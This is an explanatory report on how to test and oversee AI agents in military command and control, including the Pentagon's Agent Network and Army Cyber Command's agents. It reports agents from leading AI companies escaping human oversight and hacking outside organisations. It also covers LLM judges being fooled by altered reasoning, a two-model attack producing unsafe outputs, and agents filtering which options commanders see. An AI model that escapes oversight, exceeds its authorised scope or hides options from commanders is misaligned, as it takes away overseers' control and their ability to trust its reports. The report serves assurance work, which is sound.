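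Three of these concern what the agent may do. It works within a defined role and setting, testers can recognise an unsafe sequence of steps even when the final answer looks good, and software checks its most serious actions against rules before they take effect. For example, the naval agent might be allowed to suggest a label but not to mark a contact as harmless unless two sources agree.

Checking every sequence of an agent's steps by hand would take too long, so developers often use a language model as a judge. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the judges' false positive rate by up to 90 percent. They recommend using these judges to explore results and select cases for review, but not to certify a system.

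Another three claims concern changes over time. Testers should be able to distinguish a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation, find its cause, and correct a false memory everywhere it has spread. One proposed method is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as tested and give it some of the same inputs as the agent in use. In an invented example, the two disagree on 30 of 200 inputs. To see how much of this is ordinary variation, the testers run the frozen copy twice and find that its two runs differ on 10. The extra disagreement suggests that memory has changed the agent's behaviour. It doesn't show whether the change is for the worse, because the agent in use may have learned something true about the area.

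The last four claims concern teams of agents. Testers should measure how the team differs from its members, examine the messages between them, trace errors to their origin and detect behaviour that appears only in the group. In one experiment that the study cites, an attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent when attacking either model alone. The attacker chose that combination, so a normal military team might produce unsafe outputs much less often. But the result is a good reason to reopen an approval whenever a new agent joins a team, even if it passed its own tests.

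Many of the proposed methods come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in command and control. The ten claims are therefore better read as a plan for an assurance case than as evidence for one.

Richard and colleagues also did not assess whether people can supervise agents. That would require experiments with operators and a measured baseline of the agent's behaviour against which to judge how much operators rely on it. They write that until suitable criteria exist, the promise of human oversight "rests on the presence of an operator". The omission is reasonable for a study of test methods, but human oversight is the safeguard that the Pentagon emphasises most.

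### Agent Network

The Pentagon announced Agent Network in June 2026. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The Pentagon's AI office leads the project with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. The project builds on technology from Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra.

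The announcement promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" during development and fielding. It gives no test methods, pass marks or results, so outsiders cannot judge whether the testing addresses any of the eight problems. Stanley (2026), who headed the AI office, testified to the House Armed Services Committee in May that Maven and a related data platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in a few weeks. That figure shows how heavily the forces used existing tools, but it does not measure accuracy or cover the new agents.

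The Pentagon also says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. But an agent can narrow the options before the commander sees them. If it finds 40 possible targets and shows the commander only three, the commander may never learn about the other 37. Testers would have to examine what the agents left out as well as what they displayed. They could plant an important report in the data, such as recent evidence that a building is a school, and check whether it reaches the commander.

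Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes a defence intelligence security official not directly affiliated with the project. The official was enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents, but acknowledged that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge. If hundreds of units build their own agents, a central test office would struggle even to keep a list of what needs testing.

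### Agents that exceed their authorised scope

An agent's authorised scope is the set of actions it has permission to take. Agents from leading AI companies have escaped human oversight and hacked outside organisations, according to a DefenseScoop report summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. These incidents suggest that it is risky for a commander to control an agent only by telling it what not to do, since even leading developers have failed to keep their own agents within their authorised scope.

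Even a small failure rate matters when an agent acts often. For example, an agent that follows its instructions in 99.9 percent of its actions and takes 5,000 actions a day will break them about five times a day on average.

Limits enforced outside the model are stronger. If an agent's account can only read a database, the agent cannot use that account to delete records, whatever its instructions are. A separate program can also check each proposed action and block any that break a rule. As with the vehicle model's enforced limits, this works only for conditions that software can check.

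An example from Richard and colleagues shows how difficult the rules can be to write. An agent that allocates forces proposes to move a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes to move the unit that protects the main attack force, an hour before the attack. A rule that permits unit transfers would allow both. A better rule would require a commander's approval for any transfer that affects a unit assigned to the attack, but somebody has to foresee the need for it.

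Army Cyber Command is gradually giving its AI agents more permissions. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that people still check all of the agents' work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). The command decides task by task what an agent may eventually do alone. The Vanguard USA reports that the agents first worked in an isolated test environment, and that Eubank said none "have strayed to this point".

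The value of that record depends on how many actions it covers. If the agents had taken 300 independent actions without straying, the command could rule out only straying rates above about 1 percent, compared with rates above about 0.01 percent after 30,000 such actions. The record also applies only to the permissions the agents had at the time. An agent that could only read network logs has had no chance to disconnect the wrong computer, so the command should test the power to disconnect computers separately before granting it.
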